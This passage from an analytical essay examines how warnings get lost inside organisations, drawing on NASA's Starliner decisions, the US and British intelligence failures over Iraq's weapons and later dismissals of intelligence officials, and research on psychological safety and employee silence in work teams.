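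Some interviewees also thought the burden of proof had flipped again, so that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent body that Congress created to advise NASA, had members at the deliberations that summer. In its report on 2024, as quoted by The Spokesman-Review, the panel said the opposite, that NASA had presumed risk, demanded proof of safety and not made dissenters prove the danger. At a public briefing after the capsule's return, the panel's chair praised a "healthy safety culture", and another member took the number of people willing to speak up as a good sign, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Praises NASA’s Response To Starliner CFT Anomalies* (2024).

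Both accounts could be accurate. An observer at a meeting can hear the objections people raise but can't tell who has given up objecting. People may also have behaved better with the panel in the room. On the other hand, the investigators interviewed people after the mission had plainly failed, and Isaacman was judging a period when someone else ran the agency. The panel itself later became more critical. SpaceQ reports that the panel found NASA had failed to declare a mishap or a close call during the flight, which left staff at NASA and Boeing confused about who had the authority to decide.

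The dissenters of 2024 seem to have had two advantages over Boisjoly. The first was allies with power outside the programme. The space station's managers, the flight operations staff and NASA's technical authorities (senior engineers and safety officials who do not answer to the programme) all felt that Starliner's managers were undervaluing or ignoring them. The second was a formal way to intervene. The technical authorities exist because of *Columbia*, and the investigators found that intervention through NASA's formal governance ensured further analysis before the final decision. In 1986 the warning had to go through Reinartz, who did not pass it on.

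They could also point to another way home, a Dragon capsule, which made it possible to choose caution. Some interviewees suspected that several managers, who had learned their jobs on the shuttle, were used to accepting the risk of a return because the crew of a damaged shuttle had no alternative. It's hard to know how the argument would have ended without a Dragon.

Starliner's safe landing does not show that the objectors were wrong. During the descent, a thruster on the crew module failed, leaving a single thruster to control rotation around one axis. The investigators concluded that anyone aboard would have died if that thruster had failed too.

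Fear of punishment doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to speaking up. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that open retaliation for raising a safety concern is exceedingly unlikely at NASA, and that the panel had neither seen nor heard of any. The panel worries more about dismissive or disdainful answers. That fits the interviews, in which people complained that speaking up was pointless and unpleasant. A rule against retaliation, the usual protection for dissenters, would have done little to help them.

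The investigators also blamed the schedule. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date, so its staff spent years preparing for launches that kept slipping. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* adds that NASA was overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in space, and so accepted unrealistic schedules. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap.

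By June 2026 NASA and Boeing had both changed some of their leaders, and Boeing's mission managers were working directly with NASA's, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). Starliner's next flight will carry only cargo. The inspector general does not expect NASA to certify the spacecraft for regular crews before 2027, so NASA's managers won't have to decide again before then whether to put astronauts in it.

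## Iraq's weapons and the intelligence agencies

Unlike NASA's engineers, who could take apart and inspect the machines they argued about, intelligence analysts often have to advise on things they have never seen. By 2002 the United States had no embassy in Iraq, and United Nations weapons inspectors had been gone since 1998. That October the American agencies nevertheless told President George W. Bush and Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They said this in a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of document they write together. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 and found that nearly all of what the agencies had said was wrong.

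The most detailed account of the American failure comes from a commission that Bush appointed in 2004, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator. For its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study* (2005), the commission reviewed thousands of documents and interviewed hundreds of officials.

### What the agencies claimed

After the invasion, a team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons.

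| Subject | The estimate of October 2002 | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade (moderate confidence). | Iraq's work ended in 1991, and its ability to restart decayed. |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and mobile plants for making the agents (high confidence). | Iraq destroyed its weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War and had no mobile plants. |
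| Chemical | Iraq had agents (high confidence), had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes. | Iraq destroyed its stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production. |
| Delivery | Iraq had missiles that exceeded UN range limits, and drones probably meant for biological agents. | The agencies were right about the missiles and wrong about the drones. |

The agencies had good reason to be suspicious, and the commission didn't blame analysts for starting from the hypothesis that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons programmes again. He had used chemical weapons and obstructed inspectors, and before the Gulf War he had hidden a nuclear programme far larger than any intelligence service had suspected. But the commission did blame analysts for becoming so sure of the hypothesis that they wanted proof that Iraq had no weapons, much as NASA's managers had wanted proof that the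 O-rings would fail. In one memo for a senior official, the CIA cited years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the mobile plants were "well hidden".

Hardly anyone considered that Saddam might have given up his weapons but still wanted people to think he had them. *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program* (Petersen, 2017) summarises the Survey Group's explanation that Saddam wanted an end to sanctions, but also feared Iran and believed that American worries about his weapons had kept US forces from marching on Baghdad in 1991. Petersen, a former senior CIA officer, thinks the agencies failed to understand Saddam and mistook that failure for a technical problem.

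### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. They got samples from an intercepted shipment to Iraq. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed inside strong tubes. The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely to be casings for small artillery rockets.

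The commission thought analysts could have answered this question correctly at the time. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and the Energy Department had published the rocket's measurements in August 2001. Yet the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists in conventional weapons, called the rocket explanation highly unlikely. Its two main rocket analysts later said they hadn't known the rocket's dimensions or received the Energy Department's work. The centre's opinion made the CIA more confident in its own view.

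A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but in early September 2002 the agency rejected this as unnecessary because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. In the estimate, the agencies treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted them. But an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube for ones with looser tolerances. Iraq said, correctly, that the tubes were for rockets, but CIA analysts called this a cover story and counted it as evidence that they were for centrifuges.

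Iraq demanded more precise tubes than a rocket seemed to need, and American analysts mistook the specifications for evidence of a nuclear programme. The Survey Group traced the specifications partly to engineers' fear of the head of Iraq's military industries. He made unreasonable demands and wanted quick results, so the engineers tightened the specifications to look effective instead of working out why the rockets were inaccurate.

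The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau both recorded their dissent on the tubes in the estimate, and the CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed. This warning got much further than the one about *Challenger*, but the way the agencies combined their views weakened it. Without the tubes, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from other signs, including a report that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger, which turned out to rest on forged documents. Only the State Department's bureau rejected the conclusion. Readers learned that "most agencies" believed Iraq was rebuilding the programme, but could easily miss that the Energy Department, which had the most nuclear expertise of those agencies,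 rejected the main argument for it.

The Energy Department's position puzzled other officials. One former senior intelligence officer said it had "made sense politically but not substantively". The department's analyst at the drafting meeting denied that there had been political pressure, but came close to admitting self-censorship when he or she told the commission that "DOE didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting."

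### Curveball

The agencies' evidence for the mobile biological plants came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Department's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 reports from him, which it had received from a foreign service. According to the commission, the Defense Department's service never tried to check whether he was truthful. It saw itself as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts believed him largely because his story was detailed, technically plausible and consistent with what they already thought.

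There were early signs that Curveball might be unreliable. An American who met him in May 2000 to look for medical evidence of his claims noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In 2001 that service reported that he was "out of control". Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the mobile plants took. Analysts discounted this, speculating that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them.

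The most serious warning came around the time of the estimate. Over lunch, the head of a CIA operations division asked a representative of the foreign intelligence service whether Americans could question Curveball. The representative replied that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and said his service would deny this if anyone asked officially. The division chief said he passed this on but didn't think it was very important, because he assumed the agencies had other sources.

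On 19 December 2002 one of the division's managers argued about Curveball with an analyst from the CIA's weapons centre. The manager said that nobody had vetted him, that his information had improved suspiciously over time, and that he had become less helpful after securing residency. The analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and that another source supported them. An assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, had called the meeting. The assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case and wrote a summary that played down the manager's doubts. The manager recalled that she took her doubts to James Pavitt, the head of operations, and that he told her she wasn't qualified to judge. Pavitt did not remember meeting her but said he would have agreed that the decision belonged to the analysts.

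Before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, he spent days at the CIA trying to remove anything doubtful from his speech. He was looking for objections, but nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball. The division chief says he warned McLaughlin, and then George Tenet, the CIA director, by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin does not remember this, and Tenet says they never discussed Curveball. The commission, which did not take testimony under oath, did not resolve the conflict. It was confident that some version of the doubts had reached McLaughlin, but found that the criticism grew milder in writing and as it moved up the agency. Even the manager, preparing for the December meeting, had written that Curveball might have been embellishing "a bit".

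Some officials knew about Curveball's problems but not how much depended on him, while others knew his importance but said they had not heard about the problems. Analysts in the weapons centre knew both and still believed him. A rule protecting dissenters would have done little to help the division chief, who spoke up but didn't know how important his information was.

Another defector had described mobile laboratories. The Defense Department's intelligence service declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and the agencies used it again in the estimate and in Powell's speech. An official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two of the meetings on the speech but did not realise that the claim about laboratories came from the same man.

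### How the caveats disappeared

The agencies stated the claim about biological weapons more firmly each time they repeated it, although the commission found that nearly all the new evidence came from Curveball.

| Date | Who made the claim | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | The agencies, in a special report | One credible source suggests that Iraq has made biological agents, but the agencies cannot confirm it. |
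| October 2001 | The CIA's weapons centre | Iraq continues to make at least three agents. |
| September 2002 | Tenet, to Senate committees | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production. |
| October 2002 | The agencies, in the estimate | Iraq has biological weapons (high confidence). |

In the estimate, the agencies attributed their claims about the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". A hundred reports from one person are much weaker evidence than a few from unconnected people, because if that person is lying, all hundred may be false. The agencies also called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that what he described was technically feasible.

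Other doubts were lost because the agencies based one judgement on another. Chemical weapons analysts had been coming to think that Iraq didn't have much of a programme. Then Curveball's reports convinced them that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. They also inferred that lorries in satellite pictures were moving chemical weapons, and then, from the amount of traffic, that Iraq had recently added to its stockpile. If each inference had a 70 per cent chance of being right, the conclusion would have had a 49 per cent chance, but the agencies did not carry the uncertainty of the first into the second.

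The estimate did contain caveats. On page 13 the agencies admitted that they knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War, but they had already stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding it. The document ran to 90 pages, and busy officials tended to rely on the summary at the front. The White House had separately ordered an unclassified paper on the same subject. When officials tried to make the two documents consistent, they dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the summary.

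The President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles the president receives each morning, was worse. The commission found headlines more alarming than the text, and articles that attributed claims to several sources when nearly all the information came from one. When officials kept asking about Iraq, the agencies answered with more articles, and their number made the subject look better documented and more urgent.

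In September 2002, Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that left out the caveats in the intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which approves British intelligence assessments, endorsed it. *Policy Roundtable 1-1 (2016) on the Chilcot Inquiry* (Center, 2016) introduces several scholars' essays on how this happened. The political scientist Joshua Rovner quotes a Foreign Office press official who wanted "expressions of the authors' uncertainty" removed where they were "unnecessary and unhelpful". A defence intelligence analyst got the drafters to delete a claim that Iraq might improvise a nuclear weapon, but officials failed to consult the defence intelligence experts in the last weeks before publication.

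### Four inquiries

The US Senate's intelligence committee reported first, in July 2004. It blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, which it called "group think", and found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements. The label fits loosely, because these were large agencies rather than one close group, and they had argued over Iraq's aluminium tubes for more than a year. But they shared that presumption and relied on some of the same bad sources.

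The Silberman-Robb commission blamed poor tradecraft, which covers checking sources, questioning assumptions and stating uncertainty. It too found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgement. But Bush's order did not authorise it to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence. Colby and Baker (2014), in *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, defend the commission's independence within that limit. Baker was its general counsel. They describe how Silberman got access to the daily briefs by making clear that he would resign if the White House refused.

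Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, also published in July 2004, found no deliberate distortion, but it did find that the dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence without making clear how thin that intelligence was. Sir John Chilcot's much larger inquiry, which reported in 2016, examined ministers as well as intelligence officials and concluded that they had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. Mauroni (2016), in *Chilcot and Opening Old Wounds on WMD Intel*, points out that nobody asked the Joint Intelligence Committee to review its assessment after September 2002, even though inspectors returned to Iraq that November and their reports increasingly contradicted it. Chilcot thought the inspectors' findings should have prompted a new review. However, he found no evidence that the prime minister's office had improperly influenced the dossier.

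Chilcot's inquiry also showed how little the British cabinet weighed the advice. Louise Kettle, another contributor to Center's roundtable, reports that when ministers took collective responsibility for the war in March 2003, they had neither received nor asked for a cabinet paper on Iraq in eighteen months. She concludes from the five sets of cabinet minutes that Chilcot published that ministers discussed how to win support for an invasion far more than whether to invade.

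### The dispute over politicization

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied the failure for the CIA, with access to classified material. Jervis, quoted by Petersen, believed that even flawless analysts would and should have judged that Saddam was pursuing these weapons and probably had some, but that they should have expressed this "with much less certainty" and explained how little direct evidence they had. He rejected politicization as an explanation for the failure, and noted that even opponents of the war had not offered a more plausible account of Saddam's behaviour.

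Lower confidence could still have mattered a great deal, because what a person should conclude from new evidence depends partly on how sure they were before. Suppose Iraq hides weapons well enough that inspectors have an even chance of missing them, and that inspectors are certain to find nothing if Iraq has none. A president who starts out 95 per cent sure that Iraq has weapons should still be about 90 per cent sure after the inspectors find nothing. A president who starts at 60 per cent should drop to about 43 per cent, and might well give the inspectors more time.

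Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, gave policy pressure more weight. In a 2006 article for *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that the Bush administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. Analysts knew which findings would be welcome, and he thought they had leaned towards those findings, perhaps without noticing. The commission quotes the unnamed holder of Pillar's post as describing a "zeitgeist" of official interest in Iraq's weapons, but he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion from the evidence they had. He and Jervis therefore held similar views on whether the judgement would have changed.

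Rovner sees politicization most clearly in the British dossier. His roundtable essay argues that successive drafts became more alarming although analysts had received no new information. Once the government had published its claims, neither ministers nor intelligence chiefs wanted to revisit them, because a correction during a political fight would have embarrassed them. Jervis suggested a different reason for the failure to revisit the claims, which was that analysts saw war coming and no longer saw the point of checking. Some new intelligence did arrive before publication. Mauroni describes a September report from a source who claimed that Iraq had sped up production. British intelligence admitted in December that the source might be unreliable.

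The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) lists five signs of pressure in Washington: the vice president's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence, the speed with which the agencies wrote the estimate, the number of dissents in it, and a separate intelligence operation that political appointees had set up in the Pentagon. The paper says the shift in the agencies' judgements "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The speed and the dissents are weaker evidence than the other three signs. A senator, Richard Durbin, asked for the estimate to be produced within three weeks, and the large number of dissents also shows that agencies felt able to dissent.

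The commission thought officials were entitled to question analysts hard, even about conclusions the officials disliked. That is fair, but one-sided questioning can distort the results even if everyone is honest. Suppose analysts draft ten alarming judgements and ten reassuring ones, and three of each are wrong. Officials send back only the reassuring ones, and the analysts correct the three mistakes. The final set has thirteen alarming judgements and seven reassuring ones, and all the remaining errors exaggerate the threat. Every analyst could still truthfully say that nobody had made them change a judgement they believed.

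This is why the commission's interviews can't settle the matter. Ellen Laipson is a former vice chair of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates. In the Arms Control Association's *The Robb-Silberman Report, Intelligence, and Nonproliferation*, she praises the commission's work but objects that it asked too narrow a question, whether pressure had made analysts change their language. Analysts depended on the attention of confident officials who openly disdained contrary views, so they could work out what those officials wanted without being told.

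The timing of changes in the agencies' judgements would be better evidence of whether bad tradecraft or pressure was to blame. Bad tradecraft would have hardened judgements when new, misleading reports arrived, while pressure would have hardened them when policymakers' interest grew. The American record mostly supports bad tradecraft as the explanation for the central judgements. The CIA linked the tubes to centrifuges before the attacks of September 2001, and the biological estimates began to rise in 2000, under President Clinton. Pressure is a better explanation for the British drafts of 2002.

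Bush's officials also wanted evidence that Iraq was working with al-Qaeda, which analysts did not already believe. The British judged such cooperation "unlikely", according to Mauroni, and the CIA never endorsed an operational alliance. This suggests that pressure alone couldn't make analysts endorse a claim they didn't believe. Pressure may have affected their reports on weapons because they already believed Iraq had them, and only had to stop mentioning their doubts.

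Complete drafting histories would show whether officials' comments consistently removed doubts, and whether officials sent back alarming drafts as often as reassuring ones. Records of White House deliberations would show whether any estimate could have changed the decision to invade. The Chilcot inquiry obtained much of this material for Britain, but no American inquiry has published a comparable record.

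The agencies' behaviour after the invasion suggests that they discouraged dissent for internal reasons that did not depend on the war. By late 2003 an analyst who had investigated Curveball in Iraq had concluded that the source was a fabricator. The analyst's office director "read the riot act" to him and accused him of "making waves", and the analyst said that he was later asked to leave the weapons centre. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004. In an April 2004 staff survey, 17 per cent of the centre's analysts said that some managers' strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 per cent of all CIA analysts.

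### Rules for analysts

Bush endorsed 70 of the commission's 74 recommendations, according to Colby and Baker. The services that collect intelligence must now check the reliability of their sources before the agencies use them in an estimate. The 2004 law that created the director of national intelligence also made the director responsible for ensuring that analysts examine alternative explanations.

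The main rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the director's office issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain when a judgement has changed. It also defines words of probability, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. Analysts must keep the probability of an event separate from their confidence in the judgement. Under these rules, the agencies might have written in 2002 that Iraq was likely to have biological weapons, but that their confidence was low because nearly all the reporting on mobile plants came from one man whom they had been unable to question.

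Such a sentence would have given Powell what he was looking for. The rules would have helped less with the aluminum tubes, because the dissent was already in the document. Laipson also warns that an estimate that includes every alternative may arrive too late or be too complicated for policymakers to absorb. Analysts saw their job as warning policymakers and helping them prepare for danger, so they had little practice in arguing that things might be better than they looked.

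Britain's changes dealt more with the people involved. Butler recommended that the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee be someone beyond influence, probably in their last job. After Chilcot, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook, *The Good Operation* (2018), with guidance on "reasonable challenge". Under this guidance, staff should question plans and assumptions, and senior people should invite such questions and take them seriously. However, it relies on the people being challenged to make it work.

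Carnegie had proposed a stronger protection, a fixed term of perhaps six years for the director of central intelligence. It would have allowed the president to dismiss the director for illegal acts or gross dereliction, but not for failing to advance the president's agenda. Congress did not adopt the proposal, and the officials who oversee American intelligence analysis still have little protection against dismissal.

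### The dismissals of 2025

In March 2025 President Donald Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, an 18th-century law, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He said the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. In a memo the following month, the National Intelligence Council judged that Maduro's government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed and thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. The memo became public in early May. About a week later Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

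Gabbard's office said that she was ending the politicization of intelligence, and officials accused the two of bias against Trump. Critics, including Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that without proof of misconduct, analysts would conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. *The New York Times* then reported on emails in which Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, had asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or Trump. The council had kept its central finding. The Iraq inquiries in Washington mostly lacked this kind of evidence about drafting. The emails make the critics' reading considerably more plausible, though they don't prove why Gabbard dismissed Collins.

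The case of Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, is less clear. After American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Trump said the strikes had obliterated them. Kruse's agency estimated in a preliminary assessment, which soon leaked, that the strikes had set Iran's programme back a few months. The agency had given the assessment a low-confidence rating, as the rules require when evidence is thin, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited that rating as a reason to dismiss it. The CIA's director said newer intelligence showed severe damage that would take years to repair, and in July the Pentagon estimated the delay at up to about two years. Hegseth removed Kruse in August. Officials told reporters that Hegseth had lost confidence in Kruse but gave no detailed reason in public. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate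 intelligence committee, said the administration was treating intelligence as a loyalty test. Anger about the leak, or a real dispute over the assessment's quality, could also explain the removal.

Gabbard moved the council from the CIA's headquarters to her own office. In July she released documents that she said proved the Obama administration had politicized the assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. A bipartisan Senate report had endorsed that assessment in 2020. In August she announced plans to cut her office's staff by more than 40 per cent.

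Collins and Kruse lost their jobs after their agencies' judgements had reached the government. The dismissals could not suppress those judgements, but they could affect what other analysts write. If an analyst leaves an unwelcome finding out of a first draft, there is no email about it for a newspaper to obtain. The 2004 law gives analysts an ombudsman to hear complaints of politicization, but that official works in the office of the director who dismissed Collins.

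## Psychological safety and speaking up in work teams

Many employees in ordinary jobs also keep quiet at work. Their teams are much easier to study than a president's advisers because there are so many that researchers can compare them and sometimes run experiments. Much of this research is about psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting errors or disagreeing. The term dates from the 1960s, but Amy Edmondson of Harvard did most to make it measurable, after finding the opposite of one of her predictions about nurses.

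### The hospital units with more mistakes

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected well-led hospital units to make fewer medication errors and tested this in eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. The units that rated their nurse manager's coaching highly had more errors, with a strong correlation of 0.74.

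Nurses may get careless under a kind manager, or they may make no more mistakes than others but hide fewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unit makes 30 errors per thousand patient days and investigators learn of a fifth of them, while another makes 20 and they learn of four fifths. The investigators will record 6 errors for the first unit and 16 for the second, although the second is safer.

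Edmondson had several reasons to favour the second explanation. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, spent time in each of the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, though one unit was noticeably out of place. Errors that investigators knew about only through voluntary reports correlated 0.79 with the manager's coaching, while errors that also showed up in the charts correlated only 0.31. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to how people rated their unit. The pattern also remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

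The interviews supported the same conclusion. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine reported that nurse managers in more open units often wore scrubs instead of business suits and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

With only eight units, even the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be chance. A direct survey measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rate, which wasn't statistically significant. Edmondson also concedes that nobody could separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. Still, if carelessness were the main explanation, it should have been more visible in the charts.

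A hospital director who ranked these units by error counts would probably have praised the ones where staff were afraid to report errors. Any principal who assumes that a department with no bad news is doing well can make the same mistake. Silence also stops colleagues from catching one another's errors. Edmondson's paper opens with a patient who was being given lidocaine instead of heparin, a blood thinner. At least six professionals had been responsible for the patient's care before an evening nurse noticed.

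### Fifty-one teams at a furniture maker

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, moved from hospitals to a real manufacturer of office furniture with about 5,000 employees. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams, including sales, production, management and product development teams. She also asked managers outside each team, who received its work, to rate how well it performed. Members said how accurately seven statements described their team:

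1. The team often holds a mistake against you.
2. Members can bring up problems and tough issues.
3. People sometimes reject others for being different.
4. It is safe to take a risk on this team.
5. It is difficult to ask other members for help.
6. Nobody here would deliberately undermine my efforts.
7. My colleagues value and use my particular skills.

(Agreeing with the first, third or fifth lowers the score.)

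Members of the same team gave fairly similar answers, but teams within this one company differed a good deal. Safer teams reported more "learning behaviour", such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. The correlation was 0.80, or 0.60 when the outside managers rated the learning behaviour. Safety also had a correlation of 0.47 with the outsiders' ratings of performance. Once Edmondson controlled for learning behaviour, she could no longer detect a separate link between safety and performance. This fits her theory that feeling safe lets a team find out what it is doing wrong, but doesn't by itself please customers.

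The Stain Team, which finished furniture parts, shows how this might work. When the people next in the production process complained about drips, members thanked them and fixed the drips. One member recalled that in the past they would have looked for something the other person had done wrong. On the Publications Team, by contrast, a long-time member said the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well", and people mostly kept their questions to themselves. Resources alone can't explain the difference, because the company kept taking workers away from the Stain Team, and two other publications teams with a similar set-up did better.

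The study can't show that safety caused the learning. Edmondson surveyed each team once, and a team that performs well may come to feel safe because it has less to blame anyone for. A good leader could also produce both. The figure of 0.80 is probably too high, because the same people answered both sets of questions and some of the questions overlap. One safety item asks whether members can raise tough issues, and one learning item asks whether they speak up to test assumptions. However, Edmondson did check statistically that the two sets of questions measured separate things, and the outsiders' ratings are harder to dismiss.

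### Why people keep quiet when nobody threatens them

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as banking, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four of them had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common subject was the poor performance of a colleague or superior, followed by problems with how the organization worked.

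Only 22.5 per cent mentioned punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, while 30 per cent feared being seen as a troublemaker or complainer and 27.5 per cent feared damaging a relationship they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference. A fifth wanted to spare somebody else embarrassment or harm. One man, for example, kept quiet because his predecessor was about to retire and he didn't "want him to look bad".

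Milliken and colleagues explain how being labeled a troublemaker can do an employee almost as much damage as dismissal, even if nobody decides to punish him. Once people think of him as a troublemaker, they hear even his request for clarification as an attempt to cause trouble. They trust him less and may leave him out of discussions. He then has difficulty getting the information and cooperation he needs, so his work suffers, which seems to confirm their opinion of him.

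The interviews also show that a group can stay silent without pluralistic ignorance. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said their colleagues knew about the problem and felt equally unable to raise it, so they hadn't mistaken the others' silence for agreement. In the warehouse example, letting the seven managers discover that they agreed might therefore not have been enough to get them to speak up.

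These figures are rough, since the interviewees were part-time business students at one university who had volunteered to talk about speaking up at work. But they suggest that a boss who is pleasant and never punishes anyone can still hear very little from employees.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, offer another reason people stay silent. In interviews at a large corporation, they found that employees held back even suggestions that would have helped the company. Across four studies, they identified five beliefs that people take for granted about speaking to superiors. People assume that the boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally. They also assume that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head, that they shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of others,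 and that speaking up damages careers.

People who follow these rules may not feel afraid at all. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the researchers' explanation that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place." The rules are often sensible, since many bosses dislike surprises in public and a complaint with no evidence wastes time. But people apply them without checking whether this boss, or this problem, is an exception. The rule about solid data is especially bad for warnings, because an early warning often comes before the data do, as Thiokol's engineers found.

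### Fear and futility

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, found that making people less silent does not necessarily make them speak up more. They pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.15 between voice and silence.

On a single issue, speaking up and withholding are opposites, because you either raise it or you don't. Over a month, one person can do more of both than another. Suppose the IT manager at the furniture company notices ten problems, raises five and keeps quiet about five, while the finance manager notices one and mentions it. The IT manager has spoken up more and also withheld more. A director who counts contributions in meetings would think the IT manager was more candid.

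Voice and silence also have different main predictors. Sherf and colleagues drew on 162 papers to compare psychological safety with perceived impact, a person's sense that speaking up could change something.

| | Share explained by perceived impact | Share explained by psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

The percentages are shares of the differences that the statistical model explained, and it left much of human behaviour unexplained. The researchers then followed employees for six months. Safety and perceived impact predicted later silence and voice, but silence and voice didn't predict later safety or impact, so reverse causation is unlikely.

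This seems to conflict with the interviews, where a quarter of people gave futility as a reason for their silence. But the interviewers asked about particular occasions, when failing to speak and staying silent are the same thing. Over several months, someone who thinks speaking up is pointless may stop looking for problems and so have little to withhold. If so, that belief weakens the first of the four steps, seeing the problem, as well as the second.

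Fear and futility need different remedies. Anonymous channels and protection from punishment should lead people to withhold fewer concerns. To get people to volunteer more, a leader also has to show that speaking up works, for instance by telling the team which suggestions changed the plan and why the others didn't. The Starliner staff who asked "Why bother?" needed that evidence more than they needed anonymity or protection.

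### What happens when researchers try to raise safety

Edmondson's result has held up in a much larger set of studies. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. They tested whether psychological safety was linked to good relations with leaders, supportive colleagues and clear roles, and to outcomes such as learning, engagement and task performance. They found most of the links they expected, though the State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered* notes that many were only moderate.

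A newer meta-analysis, *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, covers 84 studies and nearly 35,000 people. More silence and less voice went with more burnout, with a correlation of 0.36. Holding worries back may wear people down, but exhausted people may also stop raising them. Sherf's team found that silence was far more strongly linked to burnout than voice was, so a manager can't assume that an employee who speaks up is fine.

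Assigning teams at random can give better evidence about causes. In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) randomly assigned teams at a global healthcare company. *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams’ Psychological Safety*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, identifies the company as Sandoz, then a division of Novartis. The researchers encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings with their staff and varied the topic. Meetings about employees' psychological needs raised safety, while meetings about getting tasks done helped only where safety was moderate. The effects were larger in teams with a male majority and under junior leaders.

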